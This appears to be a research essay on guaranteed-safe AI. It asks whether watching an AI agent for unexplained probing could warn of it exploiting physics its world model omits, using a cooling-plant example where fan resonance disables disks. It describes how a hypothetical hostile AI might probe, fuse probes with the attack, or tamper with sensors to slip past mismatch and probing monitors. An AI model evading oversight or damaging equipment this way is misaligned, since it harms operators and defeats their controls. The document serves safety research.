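# Monitoring AI agents for information gathering as a warning of unmodeled physical exploitation

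## What is the problem, and why watch for information gathering?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research proposals for holding AI systems to the standard of assurance that engineers already demand of aircraft and nuclear power plants. Before an AI system's output takes effect, a checking program must prove that the output meets a written safety requirement. The proof is about a mathematical model of the world, and every such model omits some physics. An AI system that found and exploited an omitted effect could cause the harm the proof was meant to rule out, even if the proof contained no errors.

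One possible remedy is to watch the AI system for information gathering that its job does not explain. This could serve as a warning if the AI has to measure, test or experiment before it can use an effect that is missing from the model. Nobody appears to have built and tested a complete monitor of this kind. Its parts come from separate fields: formal safety proposals, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and runtime monitoring (checking a system while it runs).

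### A proof about a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the shared architecture, which has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in terms of that model. The verifier is a program that takes the world model, the safety specification, and the AI system or one of its outputs, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. The certificate may be a full proof or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

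The method does not restrict how the AI system works internally, so it can be applied even to a neural network that nobody can interpret, provided the verifier can establish that the network's outputs satisfy the specification. This is much of the method's appeal, but it also makes the method depend heavily on the world model. Accordingly, Dalrymple and colleagues include in their definition the condition that the model should cover all future effects of the AI system that are relevant to the specification.

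Engineers can do without a world model for some purposes. A verifier can check the rule "never command a fan speed above 80 per cent" with no knowledge of the building, because it concerns only outputs. But "never let the servers overheat" concerns the consequences of those outputs. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argued that any physical kind of safety depends on consequences and so needs a model of the surroundings. The programme has since moved away from physical plant. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it has a budget of £59 million and has focused since May 2026 on verification tools and cybersecurity. The agency dropped a planned second call for applications in which software controls physical processes.

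"Proved safe relative to a model" therefore means that if the world behaves in one of the ways the model allows, the AI system meets its specification. A proof checker can verify every step of that reasoning, but it can't verify that the world behaves as the model allows. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that this only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, concedes that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that the model need not be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution.

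### Levels of description

Engineers model a system at a chosen level of detail. A model of temperatures and air flows, for example, has no variable for vibration or stray magnetic fields. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes engineering as a stack of such models, each resting on the one beneath, and gives the example of chip design, where digital logic sits on a physical layout, which sits on electrodynamics and the behaviour of solid materials. Nobody could simulate a data centre atom by atom, but one level is often enough. *In response to critiques* describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, but three extra springs in the simulation approximated it well enough for the robot to beat most human players.

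A safety proof requires more of a coarse model than beating most players does. The model must be a sound abstraction of the real system, which means that every real behaviour is covered by some behaviour the model allows. The model may also allow behaviours that the real system can't produce. For example, a model in which the temperature "stays below 50 degrees" can be correct even though it doesn't specify the exact temperature.

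A little notation shows why this is enough. Write *x* for the complete physical state of the plant and *f*(*x*) for its state one time step later. Write *a*(*x*) for the coarse description of *x*, and *G*(*a*(*x*)) for the set of coarse descriptions that the model allows at the next step. In its simplest form the abstraction is sound if

*a*(*f*(*x*)) ∈ *G*(*a*(*x*)) for every *x*.

Dalrymple and colleagues state a more general version with probabilities. Applying the condition at each step shows that every real history of the plant, coarsely described, is among the histories the model allows. So if the verifier has shown that none of the allowed histories is harmful, no real history is harmful either. This argument requires the condition to hold for every *x*. If even one physical state has a real successor outside the allowed set, the proof no longer applies from that step on.

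That condition is hard to meet for real equipment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research aim and calls them challenging to construct. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, goes further, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules that such proofs would require.

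The Rowhammer attack is an example from computer security of the chain breaking. In the digital model of a memory chip, reading one cell doesn't affect its neighbours. Omohundro explains that an attacker reads certain cells repeatedly until electrical disturbance flips nearby bits, and can use the flipped bits to extract cryptographic keys. The physics is ordinary, but people had stated their security guarantees at a level of description that left it out.

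Rowhammer is an example of unmodeled physics, meaning real physical effects that a world model omits or averages away, whether or not science knows them. In a bridge or a thermostat, such effects are hazards that occur at some rate, and a safety margin can allow for them. Omohundro distinguishes uncertain events that an adversary cannot influence, for which ordinary probability is enough, from those it can influence. An agent that searches can steer towards a state that would arise by chance once in a century and reach it on the first day. Physical exploitation means using an unmodeled effect in this way to bring about an outcome that the safety proof was meant to exclude.

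### A cooling plant with a resonance

Suppose an AI sets fan speeds in a data-centre cooling plant. Its world model tracks temperature, airflow and power once a minute. The safety specification requires that the cooling plant never stop the disks from working, and in the model, disks keep working as long as the air around them stays cool enough. The verifier proves that every fan schedule available to the AI keeps the air cool enough. But the model omits a mechanical resonance. At certain fan speeds, the vibration matches a natural frequency of the frame that holds the disks, so the frame shakes and the disks make errors. The disks can therefore fail in cool air, which the model rules out, so the abstraction is unsound and the proof does not protect the disks.

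The designers could restore soundness by letting disks in the model fail at any moment for any reason, but the verifier could then prove nothing about disks. A useful model has to rule out some events, and any event it rules out might still happen.

The controller in this example is close to real ones. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning controller that set fan speeds and water valves on a large Google server floor. Its model predicted air temperatures and pressure differences in 30-second steps, treated server power as an outside influence, and had no variable for vibration. Evidence from working sites is still limited, however. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

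Fan vibration is also a real problem for disk drives. In *Determining operating fan speed for systems containing disk drives*, a patent granted to engineers at Sun Microsystems, Cooley, Urmanov and colleagues (2009) explain that a disk's magnetic head floats about 7 nanometres above the surface and follows tracks less than about 20 nanometres wide. Resonance between the fans and the chassis can slow such a drive or make it fail. To find the dangerous speeds, a controller sweeps the fans through their usable range, logs how fast the disks read, and marks the speeds at which the rate drops.

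Sondur, Gross and Kant, in *Thermo-Mechanical Coupling Induced Performance Degradation in Storage Systems*, ran a similar sweep on a server at Oracle. They lowered the fan setting from 100 per cent to zero in steps of ten, waiting at least 20 seconds at each. Settings below 40 to 50 per cent barely affected the disks, but at full speed average write throughput fell to about 40 per cent of its maximum. They had switched off the memory buffer that normally hides disk delays, so users would usually notice a smaller slowdown. The loss grew steadily with fan speed rather than occurring only in one narrow band. Both sets of measurements concern small fans inside a server or chassis, whereas Lazic and colleagues controlled the large air-handling units on the floor, so the cooling-plant example combines two things that nobody has reported together.

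A probe is an action that is valuable to the agent at least partly because of what its result reveals. In the example, sweeping the fan speeds while reading the disk error counts is probing, and holding the fans at the bad speed to disable the disks is exploitation. A warning is useful because it gives time to respond between the two, but that time may be short. Testing eleven settings for 20 seconds each takes under four minutes, and a log with one entry a minute would hold about four entries for the whole sweep.

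### From probing to warning: five premises

The case for watching the agent rests on five premises. Each appears below with the later question that tests it.

1. To exploit unmodeled physics, the agent needs knowledge that it lacks at the outset. In the plant, it does not know which fan speeds shake the disks. (*Does exploiting unmodeled physics require experiments first?*)
2. Getting that knowledge takes probes. Manuals, training data and ordinary operating logs are not enough. (The same question.)
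3. Probes leave traces that a monitor can pick up, such as a run of fan commands. (*How could a monitor detect probing from an agent's behaviour?*)
4. Those traces differ from the traces of ordinary work. (*How can information gathering be defined and measured?* for whether anyone can state the difference precisely, and *How often would the warning be false, and when would it be absent?* for how well it holds up.)
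5. The alarm comes early enough for people to act on, or for a fallback controller, a simpler trusted system that takes over and brings the plant to a safe state. (*What should happen after an alarm, and what could replace one?*)

If ordinary work also produces sweeps, the operators get false alarms and may learn to ignore them. If any of the other four assumptions is wrong, the disks can fail with no warning, or with one that comes too late.

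A study of data-centre cooling by Lazic and colleagues gives some support to the idea that gaining useful knowledge of a system requires probing it. They compared three versions of their controller. The first learned from three hours of deliberate exploration, in which the fans and valves varied at random within safe limits. The second learned from a week of ordinary logs, which was 56 times as much data. The third learned from three hours of data gathered while it acted on its own best guesses, with no exploratory actions. At comparable water temperatures and server loads, the second controller cost 3 to 12 per cent more to run than the first, and the third cost 18 to 31 per cent more. The logs held little information because the old controllers had kept conditions so steady. They were still useful, since the controller trained on them stayed near its targets most of the time.

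The same experiment weakens the claim that probing looks different from ordinary work, because the three hours of random fan movement were part of the job. The resonance sweep in the Sun patent is also ordinary work, and Cooley and colleagues say technicians need to repeat it whenever the chassis configuration changes. An AI that swept the fans to protect the disks would leave the same record of fan speeds as one that swept them to find a way to damage the disks.

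### Two kinds of monitor

A mismatch monitor raises an alarm when observations depart from the world model's predictions. Guaranteed-safe AI proposals usually describe this kind of monitor. For example, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of the ARIA programme, defines run-time monitoring as checking incoming observations against the mathematical model. A probing monitor instead raises an alarm when the agent's actions look like information gathering that its task does not explain.

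During a sweep of the fans, the two monitors can give opposite results. The world model predicts a temperature and an airflow for whatever speeds the AI commands, the sensors confirm both, and the mismatch monitor reports nothing. It doesn't check disk errors, because the model's only prediction about them is the general rule that cool disks work. Disk problems might still affect power use, which the monitor could detect. Sondur and colleagues give the example of a 20 per cent loss of disk throughput, which makes a job run 25 per cent longer, and the extra running time uses power. But a model that takes server power as an input, as the Google one did, would adjust its predictions to the change, so there would be no mismatch to report.

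| Event in the plant | Mismatch monitor | Probing monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A temperature sensor drifts out of true | Alarm | No alarm |
| Technicians order a resonance sweep | No alarm | False alarm, unless they register the sweep first |
| The AI sweeps the fans without orders | No alarm while temperature and airflow follow the model | Alarm |
| The AI already knows the bad speed and goes straight to it | No alarm until disk failures disturb something the model predicts | No alarm |

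The probing monitor is also harder to build. A mismatch monitor needs the world model, the sensors and a threshold, while a probing monitor needs some account of which actions the task calls for and a measure of how much an action's result would reveal. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is how much the result would reduce uncertainty, on average, about a set of hypotheses that somebody has to choose.

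## What do guaranteed-safe AI proposals say about physics their models omit?

The researchers who proposed guaranteed-safe AI expected their world models to be incomplete, and they suggested several ways to cope. Some apply before the AI system runs, such as confining it to conditions where people understand the physics well, or testing its plans against many models at once. Others compare sensor readings with the model's predictions while the system runs.

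### Disabling the AI when the model looks wrong

Near the end of their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues briefly suggest monitoring the AI system as it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disabling the AI if any appear. They add that the system needs a trustworthy backup, because disabling the controller of a moving car, for example, would itself be dangerous.

In their example of a self-driving car, the designers verify the car for a set of scenarios, which specify things like the time of day, the weather and how other road users behave. Monitors check whether those assumptions still hold, and the car takes a backup action if they don't. So although the passage talks about monitoring the AI system, the monitors test the model. If the car kept swerving slightly to learn how its tyres grip, they would have no reason to act as long as the road and the weather stayed within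 the assumptions.

A safety proof applies to the real world only if the model it assumes is accurate. Run-time monitoring tests that assumption, at least for the quantities that the sensors measure. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called such monitoring an excellent idea, but one that would be pointless if anybody really had a guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", since the proof is conditional on the model.

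### What a small error rate is worth

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of an unreliable model. Suppose the safety proof covers *n* time steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. Then the AI should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

The proof applies as long as the model has made no error. If the model has made no error so far, it gets through the next step without one with probability at least 1 − *ε*, and these probabilities multiply across steps. Their product is a lower bound because many errors would be harmless.

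Even a small error rate per step weakens the bound over many steps. If *ε* is one in a million and *n* is a million, the bound is about 0.37. In the cooling plant, whose model works in one-minute steps, a million steps is just under two years. To be 99 per cent sure of safety over that period, the operators would need an *ε* of about one in a hundred million. The multiplication also assumes that *ε* limits the chance of an error at each step given that nothing has gone wrong before it. If *ε* limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the probability of safety is guaranteed only to be at least 1 − *nε*, which is zero in this example.

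A bigger difficulty is where *ε* comes from. The obvious method is to run the plant for a long time and count how often the model fails, but that count depends on which states the plant happened to visit. Write *e*(*s*) for the chance that the model errs in state *s*, and *d*(*s*) for the fraction of time the plant spends there. The measured rate is then

*ε* = Σ *d*(*s*) *e*(*s*), summed over all states.

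A new controller changes *d* but not *e*. Suppose the model always fails at the resonant fan speed, and the old controller ran the fans at that speed for one minute in a million. The measured *ε* is then one in a million. If an AI holds the fans at that speed, the model is certain to fail every minute, and the lower bound drops to zero at the first step. An AI with no bad intent could settle on the same speed to save power.

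Dalrymple and colleagues similarly object that safety tests are informative only if deployment resembles the test conditions, and they say people should assume powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. The same objection applies to an error rate measured in ordinary operation. If an agent can steer toward particular states, the bound holds only if *e*(*s*) is small in every state the agent can reach, however rare. That requirement is nearly as demanding as requiring a sound abstraction.

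They also propose deploying an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. For a single day, or 1,440 steps, the bound is 99.86 per cent. Over a string of such days, the daily bounds multiply back down to 37 per cent unless people learn something between days and correct the model. An agent that already knows the bad speed needs only a minute to exploit it.

### Staying where the physics is known

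One approach, which Dalrymple and colleagues call "very ambitious", is to prove that the world model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics. They argue that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that quantum gravity, for instance, appears irrelevant to present AI systems. A proof based on those theories would deserve confidence if the specification also required the system to stay within the domains where they are accurate.

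The same model can be used, without circular reasoning, to prove that the system stays in the domain where the model is accurate. If the system starts inside that domain, the model predicts its next state correctly. If the verifier has shown that this next state is also inside the domain, the real system is still there, and the argument repeats. The argument fails only if the model is wrong somewhere inside the domain.

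Omohundro, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The exceptions he lists are gravity as strong as that near black holes or neutron stars, the early universe, and energies above about 100 billion electronvolts per particle. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, and the Large Hadron Collider needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets to exceed 100 billion. Omohundro therefore thinks designers could calculate how much time and energy an AI would need to create conditions that known physics doesn't cover. He expects powerful hostile AI to look for flaws in the accepted theories, and would ideally like infrastructure that can detect attempts to push beyond their limits.

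That is a good argument about the laws of physics, but the cooling plant's verifier uses a model of temperature, airflow and power. That model is accurate over a much smaller domain than the Standard Model, and the limits of that domain are harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they note that even perfect physics would not be enough for safety, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Similarly, for the disks, a textbook gives the natural frequency of a simple frame as √(*k*/*m*), where *k* is its stiffness and *m* its mass, but someone has to measure both for the actual rack.

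The alternative of having a verifier calculate upwards from the basic laws of physics came up in 2023, and a reader with years of experience in quantum-chemistry simulation thought it far out of reach. Quantum chemistry calculates how electrons and atomic nuclei behave in molecules and materials. The reader said that simulating a one-nanometre cube of material took days on hundreds of processor cores if the quantum behaviour of the nuclei was included, and that simulations could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. An AI might design a machine that depended on a weak force between molecules that the usual approximations get wrong, and nobody could check the design. The reader did not think this made the whole plan unworkable. They proposed stopping the AI from running scientific experiments directly and having it hand over recipes for people to try out under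 tight security.

Omohundro responds to worries about computation by arguing that a proof needn't simulate anything. For a mass on a spring of stiffness *k*, the sum of kinetic and potential energy never changes. If that sum is *E*, the mass can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point, and proving this doesn't require calculating the motion. This particular shortcut doesn't apply to the disk frame, because a fan keeps feeding energy into it, and engineers would also need to know about the damping. Another participant in the discussion observed that engineers seldom derive their models from lower levels, and instead rely on measurements and overbuild to suppress effects they can't model.

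The two sides are largely talking about different things, since the laws of physics may be complete even if no one has calculated their consequences for a given machine. Rowhammer and the disk resonance both involve familiar physics at modest energies, so a guard against exotic physics would miss them.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about modelling more generally by arguing that the AI systems people fear most could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that wants to disable the disks only has to be right about one resonance, while the verifier's model has to be right about everything that could disable them.

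### An AI too cautious for risky experiments

An earlier version of Dalrymple's plan left out advanced physics. Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, called this version the Open Agency Architecture, and *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, April 2023) explains it. People and highly capable AI systems would build a vast simulation of the world, train an AI inside it, and verify there that the AI avoids catastrophes.

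Kolly and Segerie say the simulation needs only quantum chemistry and the levels above it, because an AI that had passed verification would be very cautious and so unlikely to attempt risky physics experiments. For example, they say the verifier would reject a plan if the AI might interfere with experiments at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, even though nobody has a unified theory of physics.

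This argument works for CERN because a model can mark the laboratory as off limits using only a location and a rule against interference, without containing any particle physics. In the cooling plant, nobody has labelled the sweep that reveals the resonance as an experiment. It is a list of permitted fan speeds, each of which keeps the air cool. To reject it as risky physics, the verifier would need a variable for vibration or a rule about unusual fan schedules, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary. The argument also assumes that dangerous uses of unmodeled physics begin with an experiment, which is disputed.

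The same gap appears at a smaller scale. To save computation, the simulation would include chemistry when a robot in a room is doing a chemistry experiment, and would generally ignore the microscopic level otherwise. Some mechanism has to select the level of detail using only the coarse description. If a robot mops a floor with two cleaning products that react with each other, that description may not show that chemistry matters, and the simulation could omit the reaction.

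A reader of Kolly and Segerie raised a similar worry about computers, asking whether the world model would have to know every undiscovered security hole, or whether a simple, conservative model could return "maybe" whenever the AI did something outside its explicit scope. A reply favoured something close to the second option, rejecting and penalising any action during training unless the model can confidently rule out that it exploits a hole. This is an improvement because nobody needs to know the particular hole in advance. But it works only if the model returns "maybe" for actions that might exploit a hole, and the cooling model would never do so for disks in cool air.

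### Judging a plan by the worst model

Dalrymple's plan also used a set of world models in place of a single one, and judged each plan by the model in which it did worst. Let *P*ₘ(harm | *π*) be the probability of harm that model *m* assigns to plan *π*, and let *δ* be the risk that people will tolerate. The verifier accepts the plan only if

*P*ₘ(harm | *π*) ≤ *δ* for every model *m* in the set.

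If any model in the set is correct, the real risk is at most *δ*, even if nobody knows which model that is or how probable each one is. The original proposal, davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, also included a verified simulator that would search for ways a plan could go wrong and feed them back into training.

Suppose the set for the cooling plant has four models: one with no resonance, and three with a resonance at 40, 60 or 80 per cent of full fan speed. A plan to hold the fans at 60 per cent is harmless in three of the models but ruins the disks in the other, so the verifier rejects it. It rejects plans to hold the fans at 40 or 80 per cent for the same reason, though at least two of the three speeds may be safe.

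A commenter on the proposal described the hope that, for any hostile AI, some model in the set captures what the AI was trying to slip past people, so the plan fails. The commenter relayed this idea without defending it, and warned that searching for an acceptable plan also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. The set has to be pessimistic enough to catch misconduct but still allow some useful plans. The commenter thought that if this balance is possible, a toy example should be able to show it, and Dalrymple apparently agreed.

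But a model can represent the misconduct only if it includes the relevant physical effect. The proposed set is convex, meaning that it includes every probabilistic mixture of its members, but mixing models can't add an effect that all of them omit. If every original model gives disks in cool air a zero chance of failing, so does every mixture. Kolly and Segerie accept this limit. They say the method helps with known uncertainties that nobody can put a probability on, but doesn't solve the problem of facts that nobody has thought of.

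Designers could add a catch-all hypothesis, a deliberately vague model in which disks may fail for reasons it does not describe whenever the fans depart from patterns that engineers have already tried. This model would flag a fan sweep even though it includes nothing about resonance. It would also rule out many harmless plans, because it treats anything new as dangerous, and a large part of the AI's job is to find new ways to run the plant.

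davidad also wanted some AI services to look for faults in the model before deployment, by generating histories that the model accepts but people find very surprising. That is a good way to find a model that allows too much. A model without the resonance has the opposite fault: the history in which cool disks fail is missing from it, so the search will never turn it up.

The proposal also relies on the model to protect the sensors. Dalrymple noted that verification against the full world model already rules out physical tampering with them. But if the AI could tamper with the sensors through an effect outside the model, the proof wouldn't cover it, and a run-time monitor would compare false readings with the model's predictions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes a more ordinary version of this risk, in which monitors, planners and recovery systems fail together because they share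 sensors or clocks.

### The ARIA programme, 2024 to 2026

The ARIA programme replaced the Open Agency Architecture. In its first thesis, from 2024, Dalrymple avoided much of the problem by choosing suitable applications. An area had to be "known in principle", with a solid scientific consensus and detailed measurements that were not too difficult to take. Its difficulty should come from the number of moving parts. His candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and medical devices.

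Dalrymple also asked for run-time monitoring of whether incoming data fit the mathematical model, especially the claims about the environment that the safety proof uses. A monitor that followed this description closely could catch more than a check on temperature and airflow. The cooling plant's proof uses the claim that disks in cool air keep working, so the monitor should receive data from the disks and would raise an alarm once they stopped working. It might not notice a sweep, because a disk that slows down for 20 seconds is still working.

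The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, but he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without one. The agency cancelled the team's selection shortly before applications closed. It put more effort into the mathematical toolkit and widened its purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

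In the May 2026 thesis, Nora Ammann wrote that the £18 million meant for machine learning had gone to tooling. She also wrote that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Its later goals still include physical control and software verified against models of the microelectronics it runs on. Proofs based on such models could cover effects like Rowhammer, if the designers think to include those effects in the models.

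Run-time monitoring remained part of the approach after these changes. Ammann lists it as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection in case others fail. For automated physical systems, she describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate covering their combined behaviour.

### What the monitors watch

Recent research on learned world models follows a similar pattern. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses safety filters that become overconfident because the underlying model is wrong. Its method uses live observations to estimate the model's prediction error and adjusts the safety estimate accordingly. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) comes closer to the problem of omitted physics because it deals with uncertainty from missing variables and relations. It recommends that models make their limits explicit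 and that systems check at run time whether critical assumptions still hold. In the cooling plant, both approaches would help only if the sweep disturbed a prediction or assumption that somebody had chosen to check.

All of these are mismatch monitors. Neither ARIA thesis nor the run-time passage in the 2024 paper mentions monitoring the agent's own information gathering. The closest Dalrymple and colleagues come is a passing suggestion that a specification might require the AI to have no incentive to find out anything about the outside world, but that is a rule to prove in advance rather than a behavior to monitor. Omohundro comes closer in wanting to detect attempts to push past the limits of known physics, but this would miss a fan sweep, which stays well within those limits.

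A probing monitor would therefore extend these proposals. It could fit into Ammann's arrangement as a second monitor that reads the controller's commands as well as the sensors and hands control to the same backup. The certificate would be harder to write, since the world model has no term for information gathering that the task does not explain.

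## Does exploiting unmodeled physics require experiments first?

A probing monitor can give a warning only if the agent still has something to find out after it starts work. In the cooling plant, the missing fact is the fan speed that shakes the disks. An AI could discover it by deliberate experiment, varying the fan speed while it reads the disk error counts. It could also infer the speed from data it already holds, such as old logs, manuals or measurements of similar machines. Or a training process could find it by blind search, trying thousands of controllers on real equipment and keeping whichever scores best. The finished controller might then favour that speed without having tested it.

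While an AI agent is at work, only deliberate experiments produce the signal the monitor looks for. An agent that infers an effect from existing knowledge relies on measurements other people made, perhaps years earlier. An agent that finds the effect by blind search runs its trials during training, when operators expect erratic behaviour and may not have switched the monitor on. Whether the monitor can observe experiments before exploitation therefore depends on the effect, what people have already recorded about it, and how the agent learned its job.

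### The dispute over nanomachines

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, started a long argument about this premise. The post disputes a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In the scenario, a hostile AI with only an internet connection designs self-replicating molecular machines, gets people to make the first ones, and soon no longer needs humans.

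The post's author took no position on whether such machines are possible, but argued that no intelligence could design a new kind without data. The design would depend partly on how the tiny parts interact with each other and their surroundings, which nobody has measured. The AI would need excellent laboratories, precisely specified experiments, prototypes, and detailed reports on how each prototype failed. People run those laboratories, so they could delay the project by years.

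Engineers sometimes get a complicated machine right the first time. The author's example was a new circuit board, which has a good chance of working at once because manufacturers have already studied every chip on it and made its behaviour predictable. Nanomachines have no comparable stock of parts. The author also didn't think simulation could make up for this, since derivations "from first principles" often leave out details that only experiments can justify.

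The author also considered whether an AI could hide its experiments, which matters most for a probing monitor. The author conceded that this could become a problem in the long run, especially if people ask the AI to solve complex problems. Over shorter periods, the author thought the AI would need facts too specific to nanomachines to learn from experiments unrelated to nanotechnology.

This is a good answer when the exploit is far from the AI's job. An AI that schedules deliveries has no reason to contact a nanotechnology laboratory, so a monitor could flag any contact with one. But the cooling AI moves the fans all day as part of its job, and that is the experiment that reveals the resonance. The plant is also made of familiar parts, many with published measurements, so it is more like the circuit board than the nanobot. The post makes a strong case that inventing new machinery takes experiments,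 but a much weaker case that misusing existing machinery does.

Yudkowsky replied that the same style of thinking would have failed on protein folding. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, which depends on a balance of many weak forces. He recalled people saying in 2008 that even a superintelligence would be very unlikely to predict that shape. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict it for proteins chosen to fold predictably. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near a superintelligence, later predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general.

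AlphaFold 2 ran no laboratory experiments, so a monitor watching for probes would have had nothing to report. But as Yudkowsky noted, it worked by finding deep patterns in an existing database of proteins. Laboratories had spent decades measuring the structures in that database. The example shows that predicting a new case doesn't always require a new experiment, but it isn't evidence against the post's narrower claim about fields where nobody has collected the data.

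One commenter pointed out that AlphaFold 2 still makes errors, particularly in long loops, and that predicting how proteins interact remained far off. The second point is weaker now, since AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts many such interactions. The same commenter worried that errors would compound. If a plan has 100 steps and each works with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole plan works only 37 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky, however, argued that the AI can choose the steps, so it only has to find a few proteins it can predict with confidence rather than predict every protein.

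Other commenters made a more general case for inference. One argued that people rely heavily on experiments because they make so many mistakes in reasoning. A mind that made far fewer could combine many faint clues and check its theories by predicting other data it already had. Another pointed to density functional theory, an approximation that gives fairly accurate results for molecules in far less time than a full quantum calculation. An AI could test a fast approximation against a slower one, or against measurements already on the internet, such as how water heats up. It would need the slower calculation only for the basic building blocks, just as chip engineers simulate a transistor in detail and then treat it as a simple component.

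The sceptics replied that some problems, such as Bitcoin mining, have no known shortcut. They added that an AI newly loose on the internet might lack the computing power for the simulations and need nanotechnology to build more.

One commenter quoted a passage from *Radical Abundance*, by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, to argue that engineering can succeed with incomplete knowledge. Drexler observes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table, or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks. But the passage also supports the post, because someone had to break samples to produce the table, even if the engineers who use it did not.

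The same commenter suggested that a design could allow for unknowns by including backups, or could run its own experiments along the way. This is a problem for a monitor that looks for probing. Suppose the cooling AI wants to disable the disks but doesn't know which fan speed is bad. It could hold the fans at each of eleven settings for several hours. Every hold would be both an experiment and an attack, and if one of the settings is bad, the disks would stop working when the AI reached it. The monitor might well raise an alarm, but people would lose the time between probing and harm that makes a warning useful.

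### When existing data settle the question

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose the AI is comparing two hypotheses: *H*₁, that the bad speed is 60 per cent of full power, and *H*₂, that it is 80 per cent. After seeing data *D*,

odds of *H*₁ against *H*₂ = (prior odds) × *P*(*D* | *H*₁) / *P*(*D* | *H*₂).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the plant's old controllers never ran the fans above 50 per cent, and behaviour below that speed gives no evidence about the answer, both hypotheses predict the same logs and the ratio is 1. More intelligence will not help the AI get the answer from those logs. It needs a new observation or some other fact, such as the stiffness and mass of the disk frame.

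If the ratio differs even slightly from 1, many observations can add up to strong evidence. A thousand independent log entries that each favour *H*₁ by 1 per cent together favour it by about 21,000 to one. People would probably miss such a faint pattern, but a machine that could calculate what each hypothesis predicts might not. The argument about simulation matters for that calculation, because a reasoner can't use the evidence unless it can work out what its theories imply.

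Logs can record an accidental experiment. Whenever technicians restart the fans, the motors pass through every speed between zero and the working speed. A log that records disk errors every second might show a brief jump at the resonance, while one with a single entry a minute would probably miss it. An AI that read the detailed log could learn which fan speed causes the errors without controlling the fans itself.

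*Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) gives examples where looking is not enough to predict what will happen, using simulated scenes that look almost the same but follow different physics. In one, a ball rolls down a ramp and hits a cup of liquid. Steel, wood and aluminium balls can look nearly identical, but they hit the cup with different momentum, so the cup may tip over or stay upright. In another, a robot arm pours liquid from one glass into another. A honey-like liquid needs a longer tilt than a water-like one to transfer the same amount.

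GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was shown still images of four ramp scenes and asked what would happen, with each prompt repeated five times. With enough context, it usually named the relevant effects, such as momentum and sloshing, but it often said only that the cup might tip when the cup did tip. V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that predicts the results of a robot's actions, was tested on planning a push against a wall. The planned push did not adapt reliably when the wall's material changed. The evidence is mostly qualitative and covers only a few scenes, so it illustrates the problem without measuring how common it is.

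Thorpe and colleagues propose that a robot handling an unknown liquid start with a probing pour. The robot makes a fixed pouring motion and records how the second glass fills, how much liquid stays behind, how much spills, and when the first drops arrive. It then compares these records with simulations at different viscosities and uses the best match to plan the real pour. Although the first pour serves to gather information, it is also a sensible part of an ordinary job.

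The paper only partly supports the need for intervention. Thorpe and colleagues say they do not think a system's dynamics are always impossible to identify. Full access to the system's state, a rich record of past interventions, measurements taken for the purpose or strong prior knowledge of the physics may be enough. For example, a label on the bottle saying "honey" could make the probing pour unnecessary. Similarly, if technicians at the cooling plant have already swept the fans for resonance and the AI can read their results, it knows which speeds are bad and could use that knowledge to protect the disks or to disable them.

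### Experiments in invented worlds

Testing whether an AI can discover physics is hard because it has already read most known physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith et al., 2026) avoids this problem by inventing 22 simulated worlds with strange laws. In some, gravity fades quickly with distance. In others, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, or a force keeps switching between attraction and repulsion.

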